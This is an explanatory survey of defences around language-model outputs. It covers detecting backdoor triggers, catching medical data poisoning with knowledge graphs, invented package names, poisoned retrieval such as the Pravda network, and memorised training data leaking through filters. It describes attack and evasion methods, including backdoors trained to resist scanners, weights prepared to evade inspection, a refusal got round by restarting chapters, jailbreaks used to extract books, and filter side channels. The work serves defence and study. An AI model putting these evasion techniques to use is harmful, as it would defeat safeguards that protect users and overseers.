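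Certainty is also less informative in agents. In *BackdoorAgent*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) compared token probabilities in agents that answer questions, write code, use websites or make driving decisions. Tokens that served the attack had higher probabilities on average, but the difference was small and inconsistent, even when the attack controlled the agent. Most of the attacks planted triggers in plans, stored documents or tool results without changing the model's weights, so the result is weaker evidence about trained backdoors. Detection is probably difficult for both kinds of attack, because a harmful decision may come many steps after the trigger, among long stretches of ordinary work.

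All these methods need token probabilities, which a provider may withhold to make its model harder to steal. An application that receives only text can instead alter the customer's message slightly, run it again and check whether the answer stays suspiciously similar. Pang and colleagues tested STRIP, an established method of this kind. On Llama models following general instructions, it flagged harmless answers more often (72.4%) than attacks (60.1%). On Qwen models, it took about 3.4 times as long as normal generation.

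*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) proposes a different test that needs only text. The tester starts with a prompt such as "How are you?" and feeds each output back as the next input, expecting a poisoned model to drift towards its poisoned material. The test suits an occasional audit of the model, since it doesn't examine individual customers' answers.

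### Scanning a model for triggers

An organisation that has a model's files can check the model for a backdoor before any customer uses it. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that needs the model's weights but no training data or knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour it causes. The scanner relies on the same repetition that ConfGuard uses.

1. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally precede a user's message and collects 510 outputs under different sampling settings. Poisoned models often reproduce their poisoned examples here, trigger included.
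2. It searches these outputs for pieces of text that keep recurring.
3. It puts each piece in front of some simple questions and scores the effect. A likely trigger lowers the entropy, makes the usual answer improbable, and receives little attention from the rest of the prompt, as if the model were processing it separately.
4. It tests the ten best candidates on further questions and reports a backdoor if any of them changes the answers enough.

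The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed output and raised no alarm on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 20%. The scanner also identified five of six models with an insecure-code backdoor. The search can succeed without recovering the exact trigger, because fragments often work. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model not to respond to fragments.

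Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) states that the scanner can't examine models available only through an API. The first step can also fail if the trigger is a topic rather than a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports drawing 512 samples from a model whose backdoor responded to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one sample was related to Harry Potter, and it would not have activated the backdoor.

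Hughes and colleagues gave the defender the model's weights and told them which behaviour to look for. The simplest method inserted about 24,000 candidate tokens, one at a time, into some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the behaviour appeared. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. However, the researchers had put the real trigger on the list, which an auditor can't do. More sophisticated searches used the model's gradients to construct a trigger, but they never found the planted one and produced general-purpose jailbreaks instead.

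Another approach is to examine the weights without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered a token of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, in two models that are tiny by current standards. When the attacker had prepared the weights to evade the scan, it recovered a token in none of 16 backdoors, and the preparation did not make the backdoors less effective.

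A defender with access to a running model's internals can also check each prompt for a trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models of 1 and 8 billion parameters that continue English prompts in French or German after a trigger. Some internal features responded reliably to triggered prompts, so they make good detectors, but switching them off rarely stopped the change of language. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. Its method masks parts of the prompt to measure each token's influence on the answer. It detected 99.3% of triggered inputs at a false positive rate of 5%, and further training with the identified trigger cut the attack's success rate from 95% to 1%.

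No method in Hughes and colleagues' tests found every backdoor, but poisoning sometimes left side effects that are easier to notice than the trigger. Some models became easy to jailbreak in general, which is a reason not to deploy them whatever the cause. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, moved by up to 10% relative to a version trained on the same data without the poison. A company that downloads a finished model has no such version. If the appliance shop did its own fine-tuning, it could make one by training a second copy only on conversations whose origin it can confirm.

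## Data poisoning: false facts and unsafe code that look normal

A medical chatbot might write "Aspirin can help prevent strokes caused by clots" or "Aspirin can treat strokes caused by bleeding". Both sentences are fluent, and neither breaks a content policy. The first is ordinary medical advice, but the second is dangerous because aspirin makes it harder for blood to clot. A check can only tell them apart if it has information about strokes.

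The backdoors in the previous section often left a trace because the model repeated one fixed string after a trigger. An attacker can spread a falsehood without either. If thousands of training documents make the same false claim in different words, the model can learn the claim and repeat it to anyone who asks about the subject. ConfGuard would probably find no long run of near-certain tokens in such an answer. A guard model may have learned the correct fact, but it learned from much the same web text. *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) warns that poisoning can also compromise language models that act as fact-checkers. The check therefore needs a reference that the attacker's documents haven't influenced.

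### One training token in 100,000

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, measured how little misinformation it takes to make a model's medical answers worse. They simulated an attack on The Pile, a public collection of text for training language models. Most of its medical material comes from PubMed's research papers and abstracts, but some is from ordinary web pages, which anyone can publish. They generated false medical articles with GPT-3.5, mixed them into the training text and trained models of 1.3 billion and 4 billion parameters from scratch. They then had the models complete prompts such as a medical term followed by "treatment", and judged hundreds of the resulting passages by hand.

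Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens made harmful passages significantly more common. For the larger model, that is one million of about 100 billion tokens. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the researchers as saying that 2,000 articles about vaccines, which cost $5 to generate, led to a 4.8% increase in harmful content. TechSpot reports that the poisoned models also produced more harmful content on medical subjects the articles had not targeted.

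The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks. One likely reason is that these tests cover all of medicine, so errors in a few subjects barely lower a model's score. A hospital that compared models by these scores would not have detected the poisoning.

Alber and colleagues also tried three common remedies: instructing the models to follow evidence-based medicine, adding relevant PubMed abstracts to the context, and fine-tuning them on 16,407 medical questions with answers. None significantly reduced the harm. This is weak evidence about commercial chatbots, because the models were small and had not been trained to follow instructions or use supplied documents.

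The number of articles an attacker would need to poison a large model is uncertain. According to TechSpot, the researchers estimated 40,000 for a 70-billion-parameter model, assuming the poisoned share of the training data must stay the same. Souly and colleagues found that a constant number of documents was enough to plant a trigger regardless of model size. This may not apply to false facts, because many genuine articles contradict a false claim about vaccines, while no clean document contradicts an invented trigger word.

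### Looking up one claim about aspirin

Alber and colleagues' defence compares each answer with a knowledge graph, a collection of facts stored as triplets (one thing, a relation, another thing). Software built the graph, BIOS, by extracting facts from PubMed, and the version they used has 21,706 medical concepts and 416,302 triplets. If a poisoned model wrote that aspirin is an effective treatment for haemorrhagic stroke, the kind caused by bleeding, the defence would check that claim against the graph.

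1. GPT-4 reads the answer and extracts the claim as a triplet: aspirin / treats / haemorrhagic stroke.
2. A small model trained on PubMed searches turns each part into a list of 768 numbers, and the software finds the terms in the graph with the most similar numbers. This lets "lung cancer" match "lung carcinoma". An exact match takes priority over a similar one. Here "treats" becomes "may treat".
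3. The software looks for aspirin / may treat / haemorrhagic stroke in the graph. The graph doesn't contain this triplet, so the verdict is "false".
4. A language-processing program looks for negation. If the answer had denied that aspirin treats haemorrhagic stroke, step 3 would have searched for the same triplet and failed in the same way. The program would then have reversed the verdict to "true".

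The application can block an answer that contains a false claim or send it to a clinician. NYU Langone, the hospital where the team works, says the check can run in near real time on ordinary hardware, though the tested version used GPT-4 for the first step.

The check caught 91.9% of harmful passages with a precision of 80.3%, which gives

F1 = 2 × 0.803 × 0.919 / (0.803 + 0.919) = 0.857

These figures look better than they are because most of the test passages were harmful. The paper's supplement also gives an accuracy of 78.1%. Given all three numbers, about 715 of every 1,000 passages must have been harmful. The check caught 657 of them but wrongly flagged about 161 of the other 285, a false positive rate of roughly 56%. If only one answer in 100 were harmful, fewer than 2% of the flagged answers would actually be harmful.

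### When the graph has no entry

Many of these false alarms probably come from step 3, which treats any claim missing from the graph as false. The graph doesn't list false claims, so the check can only establish whether a claim is among its 416,302 triplets, and many true medical statements are not. Alber and colleagues repeated the test with the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which contained only about 11% of the true relationships they looked for. Detection rose to 94.5%, mainly because the sparser graph rejected more passages of every kind, and precision fell to 72.1%.

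Zhou and colleagues' checker instead labels a claim "unverifiable" and leaves it out of the score if the graph lacks one of the claim's terms. For other claims, it follows the shortest chain of relations between the two terms and scores how well the chain fits the claim. They used a 2025 version of UMLS with 23 million relationships, and their scores agreed with clinicians' judgments considerably better than those of existing methods did. However, a false claim about a new drug goes unscored, so an attacker could concentrate on subjects the graph doesn't cover. A medical service could reasonably send unverifiable claims to a clinician, since blocking them all would make the service useless for recent treatments and letting them all through would expose patients to false claims.

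Even a complete graph of triplets would miss some errors. A triplet doesn't record a dose or a patient's age, so a check against the graph would accept "aspirin may treat fever" even when the patient is a child with flu, who shouldn't take aspirin.

The online appliance shop has an easier task. If its database lists every heater it sells and every recall, it can reject any statement about a recall that doesn't match the database, because a missing entry is good evidence that the claim is false. The shop will make few mistakes as long as it keeps the database up to date.

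### Code that works but isn't safe

Poisoned examples can also teach a coding model to suggest insecure code. Alber and colleagues classify GitHub, where programmers publish code, as a part of The Pile that is open to planted material, since anyone can contribute. An attacker could publish many sample programs that paste a customer's text straight into a database command. A model trained on them might suggest the same code to the shop's developer. The code would work in every test with ordinary names, but it would let a malicious customer alter the command.

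Models that have not been poisoned also write vulnerable code, because public code contains many unintentional mistakes. A flaw in suggested code is therefore poor evidence of poisoning, but the remedy is the same either way.

The usual check is static analysis, in which software examines code without running it. One common technique traces data from an untrusted source, such as a web form, to a sensitive operation, such as a database command. The tool flags the code if the data gets there without passing through a safe step like a parameterised query. Other checks look for outdated encryption or passwords written into the code. A developer can run these tools before accepting a suggestion, when a minute's delay matters much less than it would in a chat.

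Rice's theorem limits these tools as it limits output checks, so each raises false alarms, misses flaws, or both. Static analysis is also poor at finding flaws that depend on what the program is for. For example, a tool may miss that a refund function never checks whether the order belongs to the customer, because the code breaks no general rule and the tool has no information about who is entitled to a refund.

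### Packages that don't exist

Most programs use packages, ready-made components that developers download from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Coding models sometimes recommend a package that nobody has published. An attacker can register the invented name and upload malware under it, and the next developer who follows the same suggestion will install it. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. It doesn't require poisoned training data, since the model produces the name by mistake and the attacker only has to find it.

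Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave five models from late 2025 and early 2026 about 40,000 programming questions each, then checked whether the packages they named existed in the registries. The first three columns of figures give the share of package mentions that referred to invented packages.

| Model | Python | JavaScript | Both | Answers with an invented package |
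|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.38% | 2.04% | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.13% | 1.67% | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.64% | 2.74% | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.51% | 2.93% | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.95% | 2.67% | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the lowest figure in the last column partly because it gave no usable code for 31.5% of the questions. An earlier study by Spracklen and colleagues put the same questions to models from 2023 and 2024 and found that invented packages made up 5.2% of package mentions for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. By comparison, commercial models had improved only slightly by early 2026, while DeepSeek's open model had caught up with them.

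Small models that developers run on their own computers can invent packages far more often. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters invented 39.2% of the packages it named across four programming languages. A version about five times larger invented 12.6% in Python but 44.8% in Rust.

A registry lookup returns either a package or an error, with no threshold to tune, but it can still flag real packages by mistake. Churilov at first used lists of packages from 2025, which flagged 1,394 mentions by Claude Haiku 4.5. A later check against the live registries confirmed only 1,098 of these, so the old method would have had a precision of about 79%. In 51 of the rejected cases, the package already existed when the model named it. Another 189 were correct import statements in which the name in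 the code differs from the name in the registry, as when a Python program imports PyYAML as `yaml`.

The larger problem is that the lookup passes an invented package name once an attacker has registered it. *Names Can Hurt* (2026), which tested small local models, found that half of the names they invented already existed on PyPI as low-quality placeholders or lookalikes. Before a name is registered, trying to install the package only produces an error, but the lookup can still stop a developer from saving the name in a project's list of components, from which a later installation might fetch the attacker's version.

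Registration was much rarer for the larger models. Churilov found that someone had registered 25 of 2,282 invented names (1.1%) within about six months. At least one of the new packages contained malware. Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others, and some may belong to researchers who reserved the names to protect people. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

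All five models invented 104 of the same names, so someone who registered just one of them could reach customers of several AI companies. Outsiders can't register all of them, because the registries prohibit some and reserve others for particular organisations.

A second check should therefore cover the package's age, its publisher and any record of malware. A company can go further and let its developers install only approved packages. Since most projects use a limited set of packages, an allow-list reduces usefulness less here than it would for a chatbot's answers, and it blocks newly registered malicious packages by default.

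### Faithful quotations of poisoned sources

An attacker can also produce the same kind of output as poisoned training data without changing that data, by planting a false document where the application searches. This counts as manipulation under the CSA's definitions. Suppose a dishonest supplier describes a recalled heater as safe in a product sheet and uploads it to the appliance shop's document store. When a customer asks about the heater, the application retrieves the sheet into the model's context, and the assistant repeats the claim.

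Many applications run a reference check that flags any claim the retrieved passages don't support. This can catch details the assistant made up. The claim about the heater would pass because the sheet supports it. If the assistant had correctly written that the manufacturer recalled the heater, the check would have flagged that claim unless a retrieved passage mentioned the recall.

A passage can support a false answer even without an attacker. *MedRAGChecker* (2026) gives the example of an answer that calls aspirin safe for children with viral infections. A badly chosen passage may support this, although doctors avoid giving these children aspirin because of the risk of Reye's syndrome, a rare and serious illness. The proposed checker therefore compares the answer with the passage and combines the result with a second score from a biomedical knowledge graph.

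The shop could compare statements about safety with an official recall register that its suppliers can't edit. It should also restrict who may add documents and keep a record of each change. An output check may catch one false answer, but the planted sheet will keep causing others until somebody removes it.

### Websites written for chatbots

A chatbot that searches the web draws on pages that almost anyone can publish. The Pravda network exploits this. The Decoder describes it as about 150 pro-Kremlin websites intended to fill the internet with disinformation for AI systems to pick up. These pages cause data poisoning if developers train a model on them, and poisoned retrieval if a chatbot finds them during a search. A reader of the chatbot's answer often can't tell which has happened.

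A fabricated news report claimed that Igor Grosu, the leader of Moldova's parliament, had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. Euronews (2025) reports that six chatbots repeated this as fact, and several linked to Pravda sites. A check that compared those answers with the linked pages would have approved them.

The size of the problem is disputed. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33% of answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, object that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of questions, used obscure ones designed to evade safety filters, and counted some answers that had identified the claim as disinformation. In their own test of four chatbots, 5% of 416 answers supported a false claim and 8% linked to a Pravda site. The links appeared almost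 entirely in answers to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories. The researchers attribute this to data voids, subjects that reliable sources barely cover, so searches return whatever else exists. Their test used only 13 different questions, all in English.

NewsGuard's later audits don't settle the question. The *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) gives a rate of more than 28% for 11 chatbots in January, but that rate covers false news claims in general. A separate audit of Claude reports a change from May 2025, when the chatbot gave false information on 3 of 45 Pravda questions. Claude also repeated false pro-Iranian claims in 4 of 20 answers to ordinary questions. By contrast, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), which used 30 questions written with NewsGuard's researchers, found that chatbots did surprisingly well. The AI summaries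 above some search results gave more reason for caution.

The largest test supports the sceptics. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, put 6,000 questions to five models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10% agreed with Kremlin narratives, even when the questions came from the propaganda, and the rate was lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine.

The Global Disinformation Index got a very different result in October 2026 by asking only about data voids. In its *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated a contested or false claim in about 70% of 128 answers. Many of those answers included a warning or named the source. Claude presented the claim as true in about 20% of all its answers and Mistral in about 34%.

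The disagreement among these studies is mostly about which questions to ask. General questions about the war rarely produce propaganda, but a question about an invented event in a particular village may well do so. Data voids and manipulation can also occur together, although Alyukov and colleagues present them as competing explanations. A propagandist who invents a battle also creates a data void, because reliable reporters have no reason to cover it. One of GDI's questions was about the capture of a Ukrainian village, which GDI says never happened.

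An output check has little to compare such a claim with. GDI tried excluding known propaganda sites from Claude's search instead, using a list of 191 sites. The list reduced the number of answers with these sites in their search results from 30 of 34 to one. But the number of answers that agreed with the claim barely differed (10 and 13 of 34), though the sample was too small to detect a modest effect. This may be because other pages repeat the same stories. According to The Decoder, Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites in March 2025 and then used the network's posts on the Russian social platform VK. However, Alyukov and colleagues still found Copilot linking to Pravda sites that April.

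A check can more realistically test how an answer presents a claim. It could require the assistant to name the source of a contested report and say when no independent source has confirmed it. When Claude repeated a claim, it also warned about it or contradicted it in 60% of answers, compared with 20% for Mistral. The check would need the search records as well as the answer, because Claude sometimes used pages without citing them. It would also have to run on every answer, because replies to the same question can differ. GDI asked Mistral the same question about the village eight times, and the replies ranged from finding no evidence of a capture to reporting it as fact.

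## Sensitive data disclosure: training data repeated in answers

Training data can cause harm even if nobody has tampered with it. The appliance shop's assistant may give a stranger a delivery address that is not in the current context but that it learned from old support conversations.

A model has memorised a passage of its training data if it can reproduce the passage word for word, or nearly so. The model learns only general patterns from most text, but its parameters hold enough detail about some passages to reproduce them.

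### How researchers measure memorisation

The probability that a model writes one particular continuation of m tokens is the product of the probabilities it gives each token in turn:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_m

If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 0.99, P, the probability of generating all 50, is about 61%. At 0.9 per token, it drops to about 0.5%. To reproduce a long passage reliably, a model must therefore assign a probability close to 1 to almost every token.

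According to *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), the standard test for repeated training data is to give a model the first 50 tokens of a known 100-token training passage and check whether it writes the other 50 exactly.

A match between an answer and the training data doesn't prove memorisation, because a capable model can also guess predictable text. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how often this happens. They tested OLMo 2 32B, an open model, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 similar passages from entries too recent for it to have seen. When it had to produce only 10 tokens, the model completed 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the unseen ones. About a quarter of the apparent memorisation was therefore ordinary prediction. With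 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, so a long match is much better evidence of memorisation.

The same researchers tested how much of four books Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, had memorised. They compared each book with one that the same author published after the model was trained. A passage counted as memorised if the model gave it a higher probability than any original passage in the newer book. By this measure, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, 31.3% of *We Were Eight Years in Power* and almost nothing of *Killer Instinct*.

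Much of this text would never appear in an answer. If a passage has probability p on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Some passages that counted as memorised had about a 10⁻²¹ chance of appearing in any one attempt. Getting a 95% chance of seeing such a passage would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, or nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second. With a more realistic 100,000 attempts, Cooper and colleagues could expect to recover 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* exactly. An output check only has to handle text the model can realistically produce, though other memorised text may still matter legally.

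Repeating a passage in the training data strongly increases memorisation, because the model trains on it each time. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) tested models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters and found that the larger ones reproduced training text more closely on average. An earlier study by Carlini and colleagues, *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, found that longer prompts also draw out more memorised text, probably because a longer extract leaves fewer plausible continuations.

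Researchers were already studying such leaks by 2019. In 2021, Carlini and colleagues showed that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, could output personal information about individuals in its training data. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues extracted training text from ChatGPT. OpenAI had not published the training data, so the researchers counted only outputs of at least 50 tokens that exactly matched passages in a large collection of text OpenAI had probably used. The longest match was just over 4,000 characters.

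### Books recovered from four commercial systems

Ahmed and colleagues tested whether the safeguards in commercial systems prevent copying on a larger scale. In August and September 2025, they tried to recover thirteen books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. Eleven of the books were under copyright in the United States, including *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, *1984* and *The Hobbit*. The other two were *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. In the main experiments, the researchers supplied only a short extract from the opening of each book, and the system had to produce the rest.

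Long outputs usually contain small deviations, so an exact comparison would miss most of the copying. The researchers instead calculated near-verbatim recall:

1. Software finds the runs of words that the output and the book share in the same order.
2. It joins neighbouring runs separated by at most two words, then discards any result shorter than 20 words.
3. It joins what is left across gaps of up to ten words, then discards anything shorter than 100 words.
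4. It adds up the matching words and divides the total by the length of the book.

Two shared runs of 60 and 55 words, separated by one changed word, count as 115 words, but an isolated run of 90 words does not count. The measure therefore understates the copying but is unlikely to include coincidental matches.

The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| System | Share of the book recovered | Longest near-verbatim passage | Cost of the main run | Jailbreak used |
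|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 | Yes |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced at least 94% of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. Most attempts on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less, but that can still be a lot of text. Grok 3 produced 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, or about 3,700 words. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published in July 2025, after the developers had trained all four models, and failed to extract it from any of them.

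GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. When Ahmed and colleagues restarted from the beginning of each chapter, they recovered more text, so the model had memorised more than it produced before refusing. They warn against ranking the systems on these results, because they tuned the settings separately for each system and mostly report its best run. The results also cover only models from 2025.

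Famous novels are easy to extract because they appear in training data many times. A model is much less likely to memorise an address from a single support conversation. But a long copy of a well-known book should be among the easiest leaks to detect, since the developer can compare the output with the original, and the safeguards on at least three of the systems still let thousands of words through.

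### A verbatim-match filter, step by step

Ippolito and colleagues built a filter called MemFree that makes exactly this comparison while the model is writing. Suppose the shop wants to protect an invented sentence from a support conversation, counting each word or number as one token:

`Please deliver the blue kettle to 14 Larch Lane`

With runs of n = 5 tokens, the filter works like this:

1. Before the assistant goes into service, software cuts the sentence into every run of five consecutive tokens. There are five: "Please deliver the blue kettle", "deliver the blue kettle to", "the blue kettle to 14", "blue kettle to 14 Larch" and "kettle to 14 Larch Lane".
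2. The software stores the runs in a Bloom filter, a compact index made of a long row of zeros. For each run, several formulas calculate positions in the row, and the software changes those positions to 1.
3. During generation, the filter takes the last four tokens plus the one the model proposes next and calculates the positions for that run. If all of them are 1, it treats the run as a match. This always catches a stored run, but it occasionally flags a new run whose positions other runs happen to have filled.
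4. When the model has written "Please deliver the blue" and proposes "kettle", the filter finds a match. It rules out "kettle", and the model uses its next choice instead.

An application could also discard the whole answer and have the model generate another. This works badly when the model assigns a very high probability to a memorised passage, because it may produce the same text each time.

Now suppose the model's next choice is "teapot", after which it returns to the memorised sentence:

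`Please deliver the blue teapot to 14 Larch Lane`

All five runs in this sentence contain "teapot", so none of them is in the index. The stranger receives the complete address, and the filter caused the change that hid the address.

The index takes up little space. For the 800-gigabyte Pile, Ippolito and colleagues needed 40.5 gigabytes to store every run of ten tokens, or 1.6 gigabytes to store only the runs that occurred more than once. The smaller index covers the text that models are most likely to memorise, but it would leave out a customer's address that appears in only one conversation.

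Choosing n is a compromise because a small n blocks common phrases, while a large n lets longer copies through. Personal data makes the choice harder because a telephone number may be only a few tokens long. If n is 10, the telephone number passes whenever the words around it differ from the original.

### Near copies and the "false sense of privacy"

Ippolito and colleagues found that models often get around filters that block exact copies of training text, even without any help from the user. When the MemFree filter ruled out a token, the model sometimes substituted a misspelling, a synonym or different punctuation, then continued the memorised text. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot filtered out matches of roughly 150 characters but still produced near copies with altered capitals or spacing. Counting near copies as well as exact ones raised measured memorisation by up to a factor of two.

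The phrase "a false sense of privacy" is fair, but the MemFree filter still helps. It made outputs less similar to the training text at every model size tested, especially for passages with many duplicates. Many of the close copies that remained were lists of numbers, which is a poor result for anyone who wants to protect account or telephone numbers.

A filter can allow for small differences by counting the edits between an output and the original. But *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) found clearly memorised passages that fell outside a limit of five edits because their punctuation and formatting differed. A higher limit would catch more of these passages but also flag more harmless answers that happen to resemble an old conversation.

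### Rewriting, further training and a second model

*Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the Bloom filter but changes what happens after a match. Its system, BloomScrub, checks a finished answer for 25-character matches, ignoring capitals, spacing and punctuation, and joins overlapping matches into longer quotations. If a quotation is too long, a model rewrites the answer and the filter checks it again. If a long quotation remains after a fixed number of attempts, the application can refuse to answer.

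On one set of news articles, the longest overlap with the original text was 542 characters without protection, 73 with MemFree and 54 with BloomScrub. On another, the figures were 314, 164 and 50. BloomScrub barely changed how well the system answered factual questions, while MemFree made its answers slightly worse.

Because the rewriting keeps the facts, it suits copyright better than privacy. Copyright in the United States generally doesn't cover facts, so a news summary in new words may be acceptable. But a customer's address is just as sensitive in a rewritten sentence, and Zhang and colleagues designed the rewriting to keep names that have no substitute. To protect addresses, the shop would do better to search answers for them.

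*ParaPO* (2025) trains the model to prefer a paraphrase to the memorised original, instead of adding a filter. An instruction in the system prompt can still allow quotations, such as a famous line that a user asks for. This method has the same drawback for personal data, because a paraphrase can contain a person's address.

He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, run two models together. The "safe" model has trained only on openly licensed or public-domain text, and the more capable "risky" model may have memorised protected text. At each step, the method combines their probabilities for every possible token:

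p(token) = p_safe(token)^w × p_risky(token)^(1−w) / Z

Here w is the weight on the safe model, between 0 and 1, and Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Suppose there are only two possible next words, and the memorised one has a probability of 99% in the risky model but 10% in the safe one. Its combined probability is 77% with w = 0.5 and 38% with w = 0.75.

The method sets a budget for how far the combined probabilities may depart from the safe model's over a whole answer, rather than using a fixed w. Whatever it doesn't use on ordinary words is saved for later ones. If the prompt looks memorised, the answer starts with a smaller budget. In tests on extracts from 16 copyrighted novels, the method removed up to 75% of the difference in copying between the risky and safe models. Running a small safe model beside Llama 3.1 70B added only about 10% overhead to generation.

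The budget limits copying, but any particular passage could still be copied. The method also needs token probabilities from both models, which many commercial APIs don't provide. The shop could perhaps use its model from before fine-tuning as the safe one, since that version never saw the support conversations. But He and colleagues tested the method on novels, so their results don't show how well it would protect something as short as an address.

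### How a filter can reveal what it protects

A filter that blocks only training text reveals information about that text. If the assistant writes a long passage despite the filter, that passage was not in the filter's index of training text. If it consistently avoids an obvious continuation, the index probably contains that continuation. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi et al., 2023) calls this a side channel because the information comes from a component around the model rather than the model itself.

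The researchers demonstrated the effect on Copilot by taking code added to a popular public project on different dates and testing which parts the filter seemed to block. Copilot could write all the code added after October 2021, so GitHub had probably stopped collecting training data around then. Revealing this date did no harm, but the same reasoning could show whether a particular medical record was in a hospital's training data.

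In a second experiment, the researchers built a filter around GPT-Neo, a family of open models, and added 1,000 private keys to the filter's index. Private keys are long random strings that computers use to prove their identity. The models had never trained on these keys, so they could not have memorised them. By observing what the filter blocked, the researchers still recovered about 90% of the keys, using roughly 340,000 queries on average. The test assumed that an attacker knows the text just before the secret, which is realistic for keys because their files begin with a standard header.

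Limits on the number of queries would make this slower and easier to notice. Adding unrelated text to the index would make it harder to tell whether a passage came from the training data, but it wouldn't protect a secret stored in the index. If an address is left in the shop's training data, the model may repeat it if the index omits it, and the filter may reveal it if the index includes it. It is safer to remove addresses before training, so that the model doesn't learn them and the index doesn't have to include them.

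### Removing duplicates and adding noise

Developers can't find and remove every piece of personal data in a huge collection of text, so they also try to make memorisation less likely. The most common method is deduplication, in which software finds exact or near copies and removes the extras. This works because models memorise repeated passages most, though they can still memorise a passage that occurs only once.

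Deduplication can itself leak private information, because the presence of one record can determine whether the software deletes others. Debenedetti and colleagues showed that someone who can add to the training data could use this to find out whether a particular record was in it. They still recommend deduplication, because leaving the copies in is riskier.

Differential privacy does give a guarantee. In the usual method, the training software caps how much any single example can change the model at each step and then adds random noise. If D and D′ are two sets of training data that differ in one example, M is the training procedure and S is any set of possible resulting models, then

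Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

ε is the privacy budget, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions, such as 0.00001. Leaving δ aside, a budget of ε = 1 means that including one example in the training data can make any outcome at most e (about 2.7) times as likely. An attacker who studies the finished model therefore learns little about whether that example was in the data.

The guarantee applies to each training example separately, so if the same address appears in ten conversations, the factor for the address rises to e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Developers therefore need to remove duplicates first, but this can invalidate the calculation. Debenedetti and colleagues planted 256 near copies of one image in a training set, removed duplicates and then trained image classifiers with differential privacy. The standard calculation gave ε = 1, but their attack showed that the true value was at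 least 7.5, which raises the factor from 2.7 to about 1,800. The calculation covered only the training step, but the presence of that one image had already affected what happened to the 256 near copies when duplicates were removed. The calculation doesn't cover an output filter either, because a single training example can determine whether the filter blocks a given answer.

Differential privacy also reduces the model's quality, because noise that hides individual examples obscures useful patterns too. Ippolito and colleagues wrote in 2022 that, for this reason, no state-of-the-art large language model used it. Quality may drop more with a small fine-tuning set than with a large one, since there are fewer examples to average out the noise.

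### GEMA v OpenAI

A German court has since ruled on whether memorised text is itself an unlawful copy. GEMA, which represents composers, lyricists and music publishers in Germany, sued OpenAI over song lyrics. On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court largely upheld the claim and found that OpenAI had infringed the copyrights of nine well-known German artists, as Klos (2025) reports in *Open AI must pay GEMA licence fee for ChatGPT*. Neither side disputed that OpenAI had used the lyrics for training.

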